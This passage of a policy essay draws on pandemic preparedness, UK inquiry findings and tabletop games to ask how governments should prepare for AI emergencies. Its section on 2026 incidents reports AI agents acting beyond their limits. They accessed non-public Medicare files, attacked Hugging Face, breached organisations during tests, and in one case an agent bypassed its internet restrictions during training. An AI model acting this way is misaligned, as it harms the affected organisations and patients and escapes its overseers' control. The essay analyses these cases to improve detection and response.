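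This result depends on whose estimates of excess deaths are right. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they switched to estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on officially reported deaths, the relation disappeared. The GHS Index website acknowledges that researchers from NTI, which co-publishes the index, took part in the study. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a separate analysis, also found that correcting for missing data and age turned the relation from slightly positive to negative, though the negative relation was only just statistically significant.

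National wealth may explain much of what remains. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the relation was no longer statistically significant in most years. A high score may therefore have mainly reflected that a country was rich and well governed.

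The index's component scores are more useful to planners than its total. In the data of Ledesma and colleagues, effective government had the strongest negative correlation with deaths, at −0.60. The correlation was −0.23 for having a national emergency plan, −0.12 for exercising such plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations, and chance could easily explain the last two. Exercises could still help countries that act on the results. Jang and colleagues found that early detection was one of only two components clearly associated with fewer deaths in 2021, which is some support for spending money on early warning.

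The United States ranked first on the index but had only the 41st lowest adjusted death ratio among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues blame conflicting state policies, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public. The index could hardly have reflected these problems, because its score did not cover testing and reporting by the states, as GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* explains. The index also worked poorly for islands, where the New Zealand health briefing service PHCC reports no meaningful relation between scores and excess deaths.

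A similar index for AI would probably count testing staff, reporting laws and agreements with companies. These are worth having, but the pandemic studies give little reason to think that the country with the most of them would react fastest, so someone has to time the reaction to measure its speed.

### A plan for influenza

Britain had a pandemic plan and had rehearsed it, so its failure during COVID-19 is more instructive than that of a country with no plan. More than 235,000 people in the UK had died with COVID-19 by the end of 2023, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The UK's 2011 strategy was written for influenza. It assumed that the virus would spread whatever the government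 did, so it focused mostly on coping with the sick and the dead.

In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic. The exercise showed that Britain's plans and resources were not sufficient for such a pandemic, and it produced 22 detailed lessons. The inquiry heard that officials had completed only eight of them by June 2020. The completed work included the draft that became the Coronavirus Act. Because the exercise began in the seventh week of the imaginary outbreak, it could not test how quickly officials would notice a new disease or whether they could contain it.

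A smaller exercise that year, Exercise Alice, rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. Participants raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing that ministers faced again in 2020. Britain therefore had some warning that the next pandemic might not be influenza, but did not change its main plan in response.

Hallett made ten recommendations. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, she asked for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published results, and for outsiders to challenge official thinking. "Lastly and most importantly", she asked for a single independent statutory body to advise on preparedness for the whole system.

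The government refused to create that body. UK Government (2025) agreed that it needed more outside scrutiny to avoid groupthink, but argued that expert panels could provide it alongside existing watchdogs such as the National Audit Office. For each of the most serious risks in turn, the panels would read the plans, interview officials and publish recommendations where security allowed. Readers can compare the Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), with what the government had promised a year earlier.

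| Promise in mid-2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| National pandemic exercise in autumn 2025 | Took place as Exercise PEGASUS, the largest of its kind in UK history, with a report due in winter 2026 |
| New pandemic strategy in autumn 2025 | Published in March 2026 |
| Statement of what each lead department must do, by the end of 2025 | Due in autumn 2026 |
| Expert panels at work from April 2026 | One pilot in December 2025, full programme still to be launched |

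The Cabinet Office has also made real changes. Its pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, and it has written internal plans for each catastrophic risk, with rough thresholds at which it would take over from the lead department. But it has made the least progress on outside scrutiny, which Hallett considered most important. Two years after her report, the government had tried out one panel. In April 2026, a member of parliament asked which plans the UK Resilience Academy, which is supposed to convene the panels, had scrutinised in the past year. Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026) records the minister's reply that the Cabinet Office had "now developed" a programme.

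The government has a point that a new statutory body would have taken time to set up and might have duplicated the work of others. But a future minister could end the panels without a vote in parliament, and would be most tempted to do so after a critical report.

### What games and assessments can show

Most governments have no experience of an AI emergency, so they rely on simulations. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of them, called "Day After" games, for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners. RAND used the same name in the 1990s for exercises on other threats. Players in those exercises dealt with a future crisis, then returned to the present to decide what should have been in place before the crisis.

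A series of those exercises on cyberattacks led RAND to recommend in 1996 that the US government first decide who was in charge and put that person in the Executive Office of the President. Thirty years later, Mengesha and colleagues gave much the same advice for AI. The exercises seem good at showing that no one is clearly in charge, but the same finding can come up for decades without anyone acting on it.

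Games can also show how much a plan depends on its assumptions. In the 2024 war games that Sarma and colleagues describe, players' advice changed with how much time they thought they had. An organiser could test this by giving three groups the same incident and telling one it has a week, another a month and the third a year. If all three choose the same first step, the government can safely prepare it now.

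A game usually starts when the facilitator announces the crisis, so it doesn't test how long people would take to notice it. The players know something is about to happen and have set aside time for it. They can shut down a data centre without facing a lawsuit or complaints from hospitals, so they probably decide faster than real ministers would. The facilitator also decides what effect their decision has. A game about AI depends on its designers' guesses about what the AI would do, and nobody can yet check those guesses against a real case.

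In Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, officials judge whether 23 of the state's response capabilities could handle the worst cases that the government considers reasonable. In 2026 they used a *red team* for the first time, with support from the Government Office for Science. A red team's job is to attack the assumptions in a plan. The Cabinet Office says the government is "actively addressing the systemic findings", but its report does not describe them. There are good reasons not to publish a list of national weaknesses, but a committee of parliament could still examine the list in private, and the government could publish how many problems it had fixed.

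The assessment was not designed for AI. Britain's official risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up slowly, rather than a possible sudden emergency. Mengesha and colleagues therefore conclude that the assessment is the only working way the UK might prepare for an acute AI crisis. They also found no body responsible for working out, across departments, what such a crisis would require. They recommend giving the assessment a wide set of AI scenarios and revisiting them regularly, because a fixed set goes out of date, as an American one from the mid-2000s did.

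### The AI incidents of 2026

Real incidents test how quickly a government finds out about a problem, a step that games leave out. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days later. Until then, unless it had found the problem itself, it could not check what else the agent had seen, repair the portal or decide whether to warn patients.

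The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came to light much sooner. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). For four days, the attack was public but its source was unknown, even to OpenAI.

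Two other cases show how much the delay can vary. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's account of the incident, described in Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), was public by 25 September.

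| Incident | Date | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's faulty tests | From April | The public, 30 July | About three months or more for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The public, 16 July | 3 days after it ended |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | The public, by 25 September | 5 days at most |

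OpenAI may have become faster after the summer, but one quick report is not much evidence, and the company was under far more scrutiny by September. The table also omits incidents that nobody has noticed yet, so the typical delay is probably longer than in these four cases.

The Hugging Face case moved quickly because the victim detected the attack and disclosed it. A government that accepted reports only from AI developers might have heard nothing before 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents. Accepting reports from victims too could have let it start work at least four days earlier. Hospitals and small public agencies are less likely than a technology company to detect such an intrusion, so the developer's report matters most for them.

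The 84 days in the Medicare case were 28 times the 72 hours that New York's RAISE Act will allow for reporting a safety incident. But a legal deadline normally starts when the company learns of the incident. A deadline with a serious fine might have cut the delay to days if OpenAI knew and waited. If it did not know, a deadline would not have helped, and the remedy would have been better monitoring of its agents. An investigation should establish when the incident happened and when OpenAI learned of it, because slow detection and slow reporting call for different laws. An American state law would also send the report to a state government, which would still have to notify the Australian government.

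Delay does more harm when AI is advancing quickly. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, that length grows by about 60 per cent in 84 days. By the time a government hears about an incident, companies may already be using more capable systems than the one that caused it.

The American government was slow to decide on a response after learning of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack on 26 August, and Senator Hawley opened an inquiry in early September. The voluntary White House accord followed on 29 September, 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act reached Congress a week after the disclosure, but its sponsors had been working on it since before the attack. The companies imposed the quickest restraints by pausing some of their own work.

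A government could understandably take seventy-five days to decide how to respond to a new kind of incident. The attack did limited damage, and a rushed law might have been a bad one. But officials did not need a new law to decide who should take the call, whom to warn and which company to question. They would have had to make those decisions within hours if the agents had still been spreading through other companies' computers.

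A government can run an unannounced drill to measure these delays before the next incident. An AI company could submit a realistic report on a Saturday evening, and only a few people on each side would know it was a test. An observer would record when an official read the report, when someone with legal authority heard about it, and when a cloud provider confirmed that it could cut off the agents' computers. The drill would replace guesses about the first few hours with measured times, though it would not show whether ministers would make a good decision under real pressure. Repeating it after six months would show whether anyone had fixed the problems.

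### Signs that a plan exists only on paper

- **It counts resources but gives no times.** The United States came first in the 2019 index and then lost weeks to its own testing rules.
- **It fits one version of the danger.** Britain's strategy was for influenza, although Exercise Alice had rehearsed a coronavirus.
- **Lessons stay open for years.** Fourteen of the 22 from Exercise Cygnus were unfinished in June 2020.
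- **Only the government can see the results.** The Cabinet Office has not published what the red team found in 2026.
- **Outside scrutiny is always about to begin.** Britain's expert panels were due to start work in April 2026 and had got no further than a pilot by July.
- **No one has the job of preparing for this kind of crisis.** Mengesha and colleagues could not find an owner for that work on AI in the British government.
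- **The government depends on the company that caused the incident to report it.** Australia waited 84 days.
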